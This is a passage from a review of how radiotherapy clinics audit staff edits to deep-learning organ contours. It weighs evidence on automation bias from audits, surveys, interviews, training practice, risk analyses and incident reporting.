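Experiments on contour editing are usually short, and the clinicians know researchers will examine their work. A clinic's own records cover ordinary patients over months or years. If the clinic saves every automated contour before anyone changes it, an editing audit can compare these contours with the versions the oncologist approved, across many patients. Audits have found that clinicians leave many organ contours untouched, and some have found that editing falls over time. Audits give much weaker evidence on whether this is a problem, because the approved contour is itself the result of the review being assessed.

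### How an editing audit works

A script pairs each automated contour with the approved contour for the same organ and patient. For each pair, it calculates a similarity measure, such as the surface Dice score. It also counts the identical pairs, in which nobody edited the automated contour. Staff can sort the results by organ, user and month, and look up the patients whose contours changed far more than usual.

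The similarity score and the share of contours left unedited can change independently. A radiographer who shifts one slice of a bladder contour by 1 mm has edited it, but at a tolerance of 3 mm the surface Dice score stays at 1. If she leaves 19 bladder contours unedited and redraws half of the twentieth, the unedited share is 95%, but the twentieth contour's score is very low.

Neither number measures the error that remains after review. As in the American trial of trainees, the record includes only the part of an error that the reviewer removed. If the draft is 10 mm out of place and reviewers leave 70% of that error, about the average in the Essen experiment, the audit records an edit of 3 mm, and 7 mm of error remains. Suppose the typical edit has halved to 1.5 mm a year later. New software could have halved the draft's error while reviewers still leave 70% of it, in which case 3.5 mm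 remains. Or the software could be the same and reviewers now leave 85% of the error, in which case 8.5 mm remains.

### Early audits mapped where staff edited

Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020) studied 103 head and neck patients in Groningen in *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*. Mirada's deep learning tool had drafted the patients' contours during its first year or so of clinical use there. The researchers deformed every patient's contour to fit one common shape for each organ. At each point on that shape, they calculated the median edit and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A large median with a narrow range suggests an error the software makes in nearly every patient, while a small median with a wide range suggests occasional failures or disagreement among the staff.

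The median edit was below 2 mm for every organ, and staff edited the brainstem very little. The maps also showed a fault in the lower jaw contours, where the software appeared to be deleting small disconnected pieces, which led to a fix. Radiographers moved more than a third of the spinal cord's surface points by at least 10 mm, nearly all at the lower end, where they sometimes extended the contour by 80 mm. The guideline lets that end vary with the position of the target, so these large edits had little to do with accuracy.

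Some of the edits were probably mistakes. Staff sometimes included the lips when contouring the lining of the cheek, and they often drew the throat muscles further forward than the guideline describes. An audit that treats the approved contour as correct would count both as errors by the software.

Overall, the Groningen staff made the contours larger. Vaassen, Boukerroui and colleagues found the same tendency in 350 lung and 362 breast cancer patients (*Real-world analysis of manual editing of deep learning contouring*, 2022). The median edit for each organ was below 1 mm, though most organs had places where staff made large changes. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many people's contours averages out their differences and so draws a smoother, smaller organ. Reviewers who stop making small outward edits will therefore leave some organs slightly too small, which matters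 mainly beside the target.

Vaassen and colleagues also found that some groups of patients needed a separate model because they differed from the training data. They recommend repeating the audit whenever a clinic changes its procedures or scan settings. A new scanning protocol can therefore increase editing even when the software and staff stay the same.

Wong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy planning structures*, compared measured edits with the amount of editing that staff reported. Two Canadian cancer centres used an early version of Limbus on about 551 eligible patients. After contouring, staff rated the editing from 1 (minimal) to 5 (significant). For the optic chiasm, the mean rating of 3.4 was consistent with a poor mean Dice score of 0.55. For the lower jaw, staff reported more editing than for any other organ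 at risk except the chiasm, even though the automated drafts had a mean Dice score of 0.96 and a mean HD95 of about 1.5 mm.

Staff completed the form for only 32% of eligible patients, and for about 9% at one centre. Wong and colleagues measured edits only for patients with a form, so their results may not be typical. A script that runs on every patient avoids this problem. The Wong and Groningen studies both had authors who worked for the company that made the software.

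### Eighteen months of editing in a London department

The most detailed audit of organ-at-risk contours over time comes from a large London radiotherapy department. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40 users of MVision's software for 18 months. Every two months, a script compared the automated contours with the approved ones, using surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance. The script failed to select the right case for 6% of the 1,336 patients, which left 1,255. The audit included only organs with a dose limit in the clinic's protocol.

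During the audit, the share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the mean surface Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Part of this improvement came from changes to the department's contouring practice and to the software. After two months, the department began to include the neck of the femur in its femoral head contours, as the software already did. After about four months, it set the software to enlarge the spinal cord contour by 1 mm. The company also improved a contour that combined the heart with the upper part of the pulmonary artery.

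Mason and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those three organs. The mean surface Dice score stayed about the same throughout, but the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, mostly after the first two months. Since the score hardly changed, the edits that disappeared were probably mostly smaller than the 3 mm tolerance. This fits the users' explanation that they had stopped making adjustments that didn't affect the plan.

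A change in the mix of patients may also have raised the later figures. From the seventh month, the department used different software for simple prostate cases, which dropped out of the audit. The bladder and rectum contours in these cases were among those that staff edited most often, so removing them would have raised the overall unedited share even if nobody had changed how they worked. This cannot explain the rise after two months, because the prostate patients were still in the audit then.

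The table gives results for selected organs over the whole 18 months. The last column, calculated from Mason and colleagues' figures, gives the mean score of the edited contours. An unedited contour scores 1, so this mean is (m − u) / (1 − u), where u is the unedited share and m is the mean score of all contours.

| Organ | Contours | Left unedited | Mean surface Dice, all | Mean surface Dice, edited only (approximate) |
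|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 301 | 83% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kidney | 259 | 69% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Lung | 671 | 62% | 1.00 | 0.99 or more |
| Spinal cord | 231 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Parotid gland | 201 | 42% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Oesophagus | 150 | 39% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Small bowel | 127 | 38% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Femoral head | 1,156 | 36% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Heart | 327 | 34% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Optic chiasm | 24 | 25% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
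| Brainstem | 113 | 19% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Bladder | 563 | 15% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rectum | 523 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The share of contours left unedited is a rough measure of reliance. Staff changed 85% of bladder contours, but so slightly that the edited contours still averaged 0.98 in similarity to the drafts. Some of those edits may reflect under-reliance. For small bowel, staff accepted 38% of the drafts unchanged, but when they edited, they moved about a fifth of the surface by more than 3 mm.

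How often staff edited a contour only partly matched the harm an error could do. They often edited the rectum and brainstem, which can both lie against a target. They left more than half of the spinal cord contours unedited, although an error there could cause paralysis. One good reason is the extra 1 mm that the software added. Another may be that the drafts were accurate, since the cord is easier to contour than the rectum.

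The script recorded the shapes of contours but not whether anyone had viewed them, so its records cannot be used to distinguish a careful review from a quick approval. The London department required staff to review every contour, and an oncologist can scroll through a whole lung and rightly leave its contour unedited. A radiographer who corrects one slice of an oesophagus and skips the other 40 has still produced an "edited" contour.

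### Missed errors look like perfect contours

Mason and colleagues also investigated contours with unusually large edits. They found one patient with a bladder of only 2.5 cm³, one with transplanted kidneys, and one whose windpipe split into three branches. For one brain patient, staff had run the wrong contouring tool, which produced a poor brainstem contour. The software sometimes drew only the lower section of the oesophagus, as it did for 5 of 11 patients in one two-month period, and the department reported the fault to the company. In a few other cases, the draft was fine and the editor had made it worse.

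In every outlier, either staff had corrected the contour or the problem had no clinical effect. This offers limited reassurance, because the audit identified these patients by the size of the edit. If a reviewer had accepted a bad contour of the transplanted kidneys without editing it, the score would have been 1.00 and nobody would have investigated.

Control charts, which some audits borrow from manufacturing, have the same weakness. A control chart compares each new score with limits set three standard deviations above and below the usual mean. For the rectum in London, the mean was 0.96 and the standard deviation 0.08, so the upper limit would be

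0.96 + 3 × 0.08 = 1.20

The upper limit for a single rectum is above 1, the highest possible surface Dice score, so one unedited rectum can never trigger the alarm. Averaging over n contours narrows the limits to 3 × 0.08 / √n either side of the mean. If a radiographer stopped editing rectums altogether, her average would cross the upper limit only after more than 36 unedited rectums. London had about 40 users and 523 rectums in 18 months, so the average user would have seen about 13.

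Counting unedited contours would give an earlier warning for organs that usually need editing. If staff normally leave 10% of rectum contours unedited, the chance that any given three in a row are all unedited is about 1 in 1,000. For the spinal canal, where 83% are unedited, that chance is more than half, so a run of three is not a warning sign. A clinic could also search for unedited contours in patients for whom it expects automated segmentation to do poorly, such as those with a transplanted kidney or a metal hip.

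### Differences between individual clinicians

One person can stop checking contours without it showing in the department's average. Nealon, Han and Kry (2024), in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, looked for this in 500 head and neck patients whose organs an in-house system had contoured. They measured the Dice score and added path length, the length of outline that staff had to redraw. They flagged contours whose edits fell outside limits of three standard deviations.

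The share of flagged contours ranged from 1.0% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve. If edits were normally distributed, about 0.3% would be flagged, so a few contours evidently needed much more work than the rest. The causes included unusual patient positioning, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who disliked the software's style. One dosimetrist edited the contours of every organ more than the others did.

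Nealon and colleagues plotted moving averages for five dosimetrists to see whether their editing declined over time. It fell in 27 of 150 plots (18%), which they describe as possibly corresponding to automation bias. The total of 150 matches five people, 15 organs and two measures. If the plots were counted that way, the same decline could appear twice, once under each measure. Random drift would also produce some falling plots, along with a similar number of rising ones. The result is a reason to look at particular dosimetrists and organs, but it does not establish that anyone relied on the software too much.

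*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, reports a pilot at the Cypriot cancer centre that had earlier compared five commercial tools. The pilot followed four radiographers and more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. For 13 of 14 structures, the approved contours were closer to the automated drafts in routine use than at commissioning. For the brain, one radiographer made corrections similar to those at commissioning, and the other three made fewer.

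In July 2024, the researchers showed the radiographers their interim results. Over the next ten days, the average surface Dice score of one of the three who had been editing less fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning that the share of the surface this radiographer changed by more than the tolerance rose from about 5% to about a third. This shows that feedback can alter editing quickly. But if the 400 patients were spread evenly over a year and across the four radiographers, ten days would cover only about three patients each. People also tend to work differently just after learning that someone is watching them.

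The pilot had no reference contour, so it cannot show whether the extra edits made the contours better. The radiographer may have returned to correcting errors, or may have started redrawing acceptable borders to look diligent. The comparison with commissioning is also less reliable if the earlier scores came from contours that staff drew by hand, as is common in accuracy tests, because an edited draft will normally resemble the original draft more than a contour drawn from scratch would, even when everyone reviews carefully.

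The pilot also involved a commercial interest. It tested AIQUALIS, a program for monitoring automated contours, and two of its authors, Mark Gooding and Djamal Boukerroui, work for Inpictura, a company with links to the program. PTW, the equipment supplier that hosts the poster on its website, markets AIQUALIS as a way to detect automation bias. Gooding and Boukerroui also co-authored the Groningen audit and the study by Vaassen and colleagues, so a fairly small group has produced much of this evidence. *Detecting Automation Bias in Radiotherapy Contouring* (Gooding and Boukerroui, 2026) discusses the role of similarity measures in detecting the bias.

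Experience and specialisation affect editing too. In *Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*, Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues analysed 207 breast cancer plans from an automatic audit at Stanford's hospitals. They inferred from the dose which contours the planner had tried to cover with radiation. Physicians edited 53% of these target contours and 8% of the others. The two breast specialists edited 60% of the target contours, while their six colleagues edited 36%.

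The gap between 53% and 8% is what one would expect if physicians put their effort where it affects treatment. The gap between specialists and their colleagues is harder to interpret. Every edit to a lymph node region made it smaller, and edits were associated with a modest reduction in dose to the heart and lungs. The specialists may have removed tissue that the others missed, or they may have preferred tighter targets. Dubrowski and colleagues suggest that the heart and oesophagus may need little attention because physicians rarely edited them. The low editing rate does not support this conclusion, because contours also go unedited when nobody checks them.

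Asking colleagues to judge the final contours could help, although raters also differ. Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, compared radiographers' editing habits with the clinical acceptability of their contours. One radiographer consistently rated colleagues' contours lower and was unsure about several cases, relying in those cases on clinical information such as earlier surgery and the position of the tumour, which a reviewer can have but the software may lack.

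### Comparing practice before and after the software arrived

An audit that begins when the software is introduced has no record of how staff would have contoured without it. A cancer hospital in Beijing solved this by running its software on old scans. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three groups of 50 patients with rectal cancer. Oncologists treated one group before the hospital introduced its in-house deep learning tool in 2018, one while that tool was in use, and one after an update in December 2024.

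For the earliest group of patients, the researchers generated the automated contours afterwards, so no oncologist had seen them when drawing by hand. The mean Dice score between software and oncologist was 0.80 for the organs. It rose to 0.88 once oncologists started from the software's drafts. The software had not changed, and the groups were similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position, so the drafts most likely influenced the final contours.

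One way to express the size of this influence is as a share of the original disagreement:

(0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.40

About 40% of the disagreement disappeared when oncologists worked from the draft. For the target volume, the score rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, which removed about 8% of the disagreement and was not statistically significant. The oncologists seem to have followed the software less on the target than on the organs. Senior oncologists at this hospital also revised every set of contours, and the department discussed each set before treatment, so the figures describe the whole review process. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier breast radiotherapy study that used a similar method and also found that contours moved closer to the software's.

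After the update, the score for the organs rose again, from 0.88 to 0.95. This time, changes in both the software and the oncologists' habits could have contributed. The researchers did not run the new software on the earliest patients, which would have given it its own baseline. Two senior oncologists rated unedited contours from both versions without knowing which version had produced them. The newer version scored 4.02 out of 5 and the older one 3.26, so at least part of the rise probably came from better drafts.

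Wang and colleagues also report that the mean failure rate fell from 3.30% to 0.64%, where a failure is a draft whose Dice score against the approved contour was outside control limits. This rate falls if the software improves, but also if oncologists accept more bad drafts, so the blinded ratings are the stronger evidence of improvement.

Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, came closer to measuring whether the approved contours got better or worse. Their clinic introduced a deep learning tool to contour pelvic organs on low-field MRI scans. In the first 30 patients, planners left about 96% of femoral head slices, 68% of rectum slices and 60% of bladder slices unmodified.

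Three expert planners then drew consensus contours of the organs from scratch for ten patients from before the software arrived and ten from after. The researchers compared these with the contours used for treatment. The table also shows how closely the drafts matched the final contours in 20 earlier patients whose planners had not used the software and in the 30 patients who followed.

| Organ | Draft against final contour, before | Draft against final contour, after | Experts against final contour, before | Experts against final contour, after |
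|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

For all four organs, the final contours moved much closer to the software's drafts. For the femoral heads, they also moved slightly closer to the experts' contours and became more consistent, so relying on the software seems to have helped. For the rectum, they moved slightly away from the experts' contours. That shift was not statistically significant and could be due to chance with only ten patients in each group, but over-reliance would produce the same pattern. An ordinary editing audit would have shown a large fall in editing for every organ, but not whether the contours had moved closer to the experts' or further away.

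The effect on dose was small. The average difference in maximum rectal dose between expert and treatment contours was 0.1 Gy before the software was introduced and −0.9 Gy afterward. For the bladder, it went from −0.9 Gy to zero. Neither change was statistically significant. An experienced planner who reviewed the clinical contours found only four slices, in two patients, with even a low chance of affecting treatment.

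Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias was present but did little harm to planning. This seems fair for typical patients in that clinic, but the sample was too small to reveal a failure that affects one patient in 50. It also covered only the first months of use, when planners were probably still cautious.

### Why editing falls

Editing can decline for at least four reasons. The software may improve. Staff may give up personal habits and draw organs as the published guidelines define them. They may stop making edits that have no effect on the dose. They may also trust the drafts too much and miss errors that they would once have corrected. Only the last is over-reliance, and several can happen at once.

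There was some evidence in London for each harmless explanation. The new heart model needed less correction, the change in femoral head practice removed a mismatch, and users said they had stopped adjusting the spinal canal far from the target. Editing of the main airways also fell. Mason and colleagues thought this might be automation bias, although the audit included only 27 main airway contours. They thought the overall decline in editing was probably only partly deliberate, but could not tell how much of it was.

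The table below lists what each explanation predicts. In blind re-contouring, an expert draws the organ without seeing the draft or the approved contour.

| Explanation | Blind re-contouring | Dose inside the blind contour | Editing time | Trend by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Approved contours drift away from blind ones | Exceeds the planned dose in some patients | Falls even on difficult scans | Probably steeper for some users than others |
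| Better software | Unedited drafts move closer to blind contours | Matches the plan as well as before, or better | Falls after an update | All users change at about the same time |
| Move to guidelines | Approved contours move closer to blind ones that follow the guideline | Changes in a similar way across patients | Falls, then levels off | Users become more alike |
| Skipping harmless edits | Gaps grow only where the dose is insensitive to them | Hardly changes | Falls mostly away from the target | Depends on who adopts the habit |

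Blind re-contouring is the most informative test, and a clinic can keep the workload manageable by doing it on a sample. In the Beijing study, oncologists took about 18 minutes per patient to draw the pelvic organs by hand, so 20 patients would take one expert about six hours. A random sample of that size could show a general drift, but it would seldom include a rare failure. Adding patients with unusual anatomy and unedited contours would make rare failures easier to find. The expert has to follow the same guideline as the clinic, or a difference in definition will look like an error.

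The dose test can use the same blind contours. A physicist lays them over the approved plan and checks whether any organ receives a higher dose than its dose-volume histogram showed. Huang and colleagues compared plans made with edited and unedited contours, which tests whether the edits staff made were worthwhile but cannot detect necessary edits they missed. Mason and colleagues wanted to include dose in their audit but found it difficult with their current systems.

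Editing time is easier to misread. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) advise departments to track it alongside the Dice score. They warn that automation bias may be the cause if the score rises and editing time falls without a change in the model. This warning depends on the model being unchanged, because better drafts can have the same effect. Better drafts are enough to explain the results in Beijing, where the updated software cut the time for revising organ contours from 8.0 to 6.8 minutes and brought the final contours closer to the drafts.

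Editing time can also fall without any change to the model, because staff learn how it behaves. Clinical experts told NICE, which advises the health service in England on new technologies, that staff learn where a particular tool tends to go wrong. They can then go straight to those places and finish sooner. A fall in editing time is therefore more worrying if staff also stop opening the slices where the tool is known to fail. Recording which slices staff view would show this and, unlike the forms in Canada, would not depend on anyone remembering to fill in a form.

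Tracking how one user's edits change over time requires enough patients. Thirteen rectum cases per person in 18 months are too few to compare one quarter with the next, so a large department would have to pool several organs or look at longer periods. Differences between users may also reflect differences between their patients. Brouwer and colleagues found that one of three radiographers had a slightly wider range of edits, but they drew no firm conclusion because the three had not contoured comparable groups. Assigning cases at random for a few weeks would largely remove this problem.

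Editing records give a more specific sign of declining vigilance if a clinic tracks how often staff correct errors it already knows the model makes. A project in the ESTRO (2026) conference abstracts set out to do this three years after a hospital introduced its contouring model, to check whether staff were still alert to the model's known weaknesses. Suppose the software regularly ends the oesophagus contour too low, and staff extended it in 90% of affected patients in the first year but only 60% in the third. If the software and the guideline have not changed and the missing section lies near the target, none of the harmless explanations for the drop fits well.

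## Surveys, risk analyses and incident reports

Editing records cannot show why a clinician left a contour unchanged. In surveys and interviews, clinicians report how far they trust the software, though few people know how often they miss an error. In risk analyses, experts try to foresee how contouring could go wrong, and incident-reporting systems collect cases in which it did. Clinicians mostly like the software and regard their own review as the main safeguard. In one large risk analysis, the steps around that review had more possible failures than any other part of the process.

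### Surveys of oncologists and physicists

*AI for Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (Hindocha, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) reports an early British survey sent to 236 members of a Royal College of Radiologists panel, of whom 51 replied. Of those who replied, 78% thought AI would have a positive effect on radiotherapy, but only 49% thought it would reduce the risk to patients. Another 22% expected no change in risk and 4% expected more.

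The 49% is a rough figure. With 51 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, and that assumes the people who replied were typical of the panel. Depending on how many of the 185 members who didn't reply shared the view, the true share could be anywhere from 11% (25 of 236) to 89% (210 of 236). Neither extreme is likely, but with a response rate of 22%, a large error can't be ruled out.

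*Contouring in transition* reports a survey sent to 1,568 email addresses in the summer of 2024. For *ROECSG report*, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) recruited American respondents in 2025 through a mailing list for medical physicists and codes displayed at a physics conference. They used an open link, so they could not calculate a response rate.

| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Who replied | Using contouring software clinically |
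|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindocha and colleagues | 51 | 22% | 40 consultants, 7 trainees, 4 others | 45% |
| *Contouring in transition* | 163 | 12% | 118 specialists, 28 residents, 17 physicists | 66% |
| Sohn and colleagues | 80 | Unknown | 37 oncologists, 30 physicists, 13 others | 75% |

The last column is not reliable evidence of a trend. People who answer a survey about AI at a physics conference are probably more likely than most to use it, and several respondents may work at the same hospital.

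The German-speaking users estimated how often they could accept an organ contour without correction. About 17% said they could do so in a fifth of cases or fewer, and 11% said in more than four fifths. Most of the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. The answers did not differ significantly between professions or between users of different products, though some of these groups were small.

Respondents had to give a single figure covering every organ, which makes their answers hard to interpret. In the London audit, staff edited most rectum contours but left most spinal canal contours unchanged. Two oncologists who treat different cancers could therefore check equally carefully and give very different answers. The survey also received no replies from radiation therapists, although 23% of respondents said therapists did the first organ contouring in their workplace.

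Respondents to the American survey rated their trust in AI at a mean of 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 6, almost exactly the midpoint, although 89% welcomed greater use of it. Trust correlated with perceived time savings (0.57), clarity about the tool's use (0.54) and self-rated understanding of how developers build AI (0.51). Sohn and colleagues conclude that trust comes from practical benefit rather than technical understanding, but their figures do not support this well because the three correlations did not differ significantly. Users trusted AI no more than non-users did, which is surprising if trust grows with experience, though there were only 12 non-users.

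An overall trust score also cannot show whether trust is well placed. A well-calibrated oncologist might give the software 6 for lungs and 2 for the oesophagus. A colleague who gives it 4 for both has the same average but will check the lungs too closely and the oesophagus too little.

Of the 68 American respondents who used AI, 60% said it automated tasks without influencing clinical judgement. They may have meant decisions such as whom to treat and at what dose. The claim is doubtful for contours, because the oncologists in Beijing drew organ outlines closer to the software's when they started from its drafts.

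Surveys rarely cover individual organs. In one from 2020 that did, *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, staff rated their confidence in their own contouring from 1 (extremely confident) to 5 (not at all confident). The median was 1 for the bladder, lungs, spinal cord, oesophagus and rectum, 2 for the brainstem, parotid and cochlea, and 3 for the brachial plexus, the network of nerves from the neck to the arm.

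The Iranian study showed that clinicians can be confident in contouring the rectum and still disagree about how to do it. A reviewer who feels certain where the rectum ends will not question a draft contour that ends there, even if a colleague would end it 2 cm higher.

### Interviews at five English cancer centres

Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, interviewed 15 radiographers or dosimetrists, 9 clinical scientists and 8 oncologists at centres that had used contouring software for at least a year. Everyone reported benefits, and one oncologist said the department could no longer do without it. Another estimated that about 75% of contours needed almost no work, 25% needed small changes and perhaps 2% had to be redrawn from scratch.

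Staff also described the software's mistakes. For patients treated face down in one radiographer's department, it drew a femoral head outside the body and swapped left and right. An oncologist said that contours "get in a muddle" after surgery. Staff generally treated the software as a not very bright assistant whose work needed checking. Baeza and colleagues think this partly explains its popularity, because a tool that makes basic errors does not threaten anyone's professional standing.

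Low expectations should offer some protection against automation bias, since people who expect mistakes have a reason to look for them. But staff can only describe the mistakes they caught. A femoral head contoured outside the body is hard to miss, whereas a radiographer who approved a spinal cord contour that was 2 mm too narrow would not know she had missed an error. If she knows only of obvious errors, she may come to believe that all the software's errors are obvious.

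Baeza and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that the software's output is not opaque, because an expert can judge a contour by looking at it. Experts can catch gross errors this way, but in the Basel study the spinal cord contour linked to the largest rise in dose looked almost perfect.

The interviews also show how responsibility can become spread among staff. Oncologists regarded themselves as accountable for the contours, while other staff deferred to the oncologist who would review them later. Two checks are much safer than one only if each person checks as carefully as they would alone. If a radiographer and an oncologist each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both. If each relies on the other and misses 50%, 25% get through. The share will be higher if both tend to miss the same errors.

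Clinicians told the researchers that they reviewed a contour in the same way whether software or a colleague had drafted it, though the researchers did not observe any reviews. This may not be the best approach, because software and colleagues make different mistakes. A trained colleague is unlikely to swap left and right or to draw a gland that surgeons have removed, so a reviewer used to colleagues' work might not think to check for either error.

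Staff did not necessarily spend the time they saved on checking. Some used it to improve treatment plans, but a clinical scientist pointed out that the department was also treating more patients and would otherwise have needed more staff. In adaptive radiotherapy, a longer check can itself make the contours less accurate. One radiographer explained that in even five extra minutes, the bladder can fill enough to push the target away from where she has just outlined it.

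### Whether trainees lose contouring practice

Drawing organs by hand is one of the ways residents learn to read a scan, and they need that skill to notice when segmentation software is wrong. In *Contouring in transition*, a third of respondents reported that residents did the first organ contouring at their workplace. Of all respondents, 46.6% thought growing use of automated segmentation would weaken residents' understanding of cross-sectional anatomy. Physicists (median 4 on a five-point scale) agreed more strongly than physicians (median 3). Specialists and residents did not differ significantly.

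Many current residents may never have worked without automated segmentation software. In a survey of 149 residents (131 in France, the rest in North America) reported in the ESTRO (2026) conference abstracts, 95% had worked with departments that used AI to contour organs at risk.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Auto-Contouring on Resident Education* (Qian, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer disagreement between residents and their teachers at a single institution. *Auto-Contouring in Residency* (Thompson, 2025), an essay by a resident in Florida, describes both sides of the disagreement as reported in an earlier survey by the same team. The teachers said that some of the automated contours they reviewed were wrong, and that they could not tell whether the residents had noticed. They also thought that residents learned less anatomy from CT scans because they no longer drew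 the same organs repeatedly.

The residents believed automated contours had improved their understanding of anatomy. They knew the drafts needed review, and said the time saved improved their lives and left more room for other learning. Both groups thought the software had helped the clinic's workflow and residents' education overall.

Neither group's opinion measures skill, so the main question remains open. A resident who has drawn the oesophagus by hand only a few times may not know what she has failed to learn. Teachers who learned by hand may overrate that method, and they could not see what the residents had noticed. A better test would have residents contour several organs unaided at the start and end of a year, then compare the results between training programmes with different rules on software.

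In *When it Comes to AI Auto-Contouring*, a post about the research by Qian and colleagues, Ghiam reports that across more than 1,500 organ contours, residents made 97% of the edits before the supervising physician opened the case. Ghiam takes this as a sign that residents still follow the basics. It shows at least that they were not simply passing the automated drafts on.

But 97% is a share of edits, not errors. If residents made 97 edits and their supervisors made 3, the supervisors may have corrected all the remaining errors or only 3 of 30. The teachers' complaint about incorrect contours suggests that the residents missed at least some errors.

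According to Thompson, some training programmes ban automated contours, some allow unrestricted use, and some make residents draw by hand in their first year of specialist training. Thompson's programme had no rule, but senior colleagues recommended drawing the organs freehand for the first few patients with each type of cancer and then comparing the result with the software's contours. Drawing first makes the resident decide where the border lies before the software's contour can influence her. The English centres also teach manual contouring before trainees use the software.

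Thompson's fellow residents often used automated contours for large solid organs such as the liver and lungs, but drew the bowel and oesophagus by hand. This fits the accuracy studies well and gives residents practice on the organs where they will most often need to correct the software. Thompson still wonders about having become too reliant on it. Overreliance would matter in practice because one of the department's treatment machines has no contouring software, so residents must draw every organ themselves for that machine.

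### How experts score the risks

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method from engineering for finding weak points before anyone is hurt. A team of clinicians and physicists lists the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. The team then scores each failure, typically from 1 to 10, for the severity of the harm (S), how often it is likely to occur (O), and how hard it would be to detect before it reached the patient (D). The product ranks the failures:

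risk priority number = S × O × D

Suppose a spinal cord contour stops 2 mm short on the side facing the target. The team might score this error 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, which multiply to give 216. A slightly ragged bladder contour that doesn't affect the dose might score 1 × 8 × 2, or 16, so the team would deal with the spinal cord first.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because if each spinal cord score could be one point higher or lower, the product could range from 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 to 10 × 4 × 9 = 360. Multiplying also lets a low score offset a high one. A failure that could paralyse a patient, scored 9 × 2 × 4, has the same product as a minor one scored 3 × 4 × 6, so many teams would also review any failure with a high severity score separately.

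*Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* reports that Nealon and colleagues identified 290 possible failures when they analysed a contouring and planning tool that their own institution was developing. The largest group concerned the steps in which staff edit, review and upload contours.

The result is a useful warning because clinics count on these same steps to catch the software's mistakes. But a large group of failures is not necessarily high-risk, because the number depends partly on how finely the team divided each step, and 20 unlikely or harmless failures may matter less than one serious failure elsewhere. Analysts at the institution building a tool may also find it easier to imagine users' mistakes than faults in the tool's design.

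The review gives its own list of possible failures for software that draws target volumes, separating faults in the model from mistakes by the user. The model may fail because of poor image quality, differences in resolution, unusual patients or tumours, or training contours that define the target differently from the clinic.

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019) examined an earlier stage of the planning software that the ARCHERY trial later tested. The analysis did not cover failures in automatic contouring. The paper describes plans to add them before extending the software to head and neck cancer, where other groups had identified contouring as a high-risk step. It acknowledges that its risk scores are subjective and reflect the experience and bias of the team that gave them.

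They also warn that their scores assume certain procedures are in place, which may not be true in clinics with different resources. For contouring, the key assumption is that a competent reviewer has enough time. A spinal cord error might score 3 for detectability in a department where two people check every slice, but 8 in one where a single oncologist approves contours at the end of a long clinic.

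The editing experiments raise another problem with the detectability score. A team usually thinks of an error as either caught or missed, but the physicians in Essen often corrected an error only partly, and a team would probably count such an error as detected.

Detection may also get worse as the software gets better. Suppose an old version fails badly on 10% of contours and reviewers miss a tenth of those failures, so 1% of contours reach the plan with a serious error. An update cuts the failure rate to 2%, but reviewers now see so few failures that they stop looking carefully and miss half of them, which again leaves 1%. A team that lowered the occurrence score after the update but left the detectability score alone would record a lower risk, even though just as many serious errors reached the plan.

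### Incident reports, device reports and recalls

Incident-learning systems collect reports of errors and near misses so that other clinics can avoid them. Professional societies for American radiation oncologists and medical physicists sponsor one, RO-ILS, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs another, SAFRON, for clinics worldwide. Reporting to both is voluntary. Regulators collect reports about the products used in treatment. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. A company may recall a faulty product, which for software can mean warning users and sending them a corrected version.

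A well-written report can establish that a particular failure happened to a real patient and how somebody discovered it. A count of reports does not give a failure rate, because the systems do not record how many contours the software drew without incident. Even the number of harmful errors is uncertain, since an error has to pass through several stages before it becomes a report:

reports = patients × failure rate × share missed in review × share noticed later × share reported

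Suppose software draws contours for 100,000 patients and makes a serious error in 1% of them. Reviewers miss 20% of those errors, so 200 patients are treated using a seriously wrong contour. If staff later notice 5% of these cases and report a fifth of the ones they notice, the incident-reporting system receives two reports.

Clinicians probably notice only a small share of contouring errors later, because the harm looks like an ordinary side effect. Dry mouth and rectal bleeding also occur after correctly planned treatment, sometimes months or years afterwards, so a doctor who sees either has little reason to check the contours on the old scan. Some errors will be found sooner, for example when a colleague reviews the plan or the patient needs a new one.

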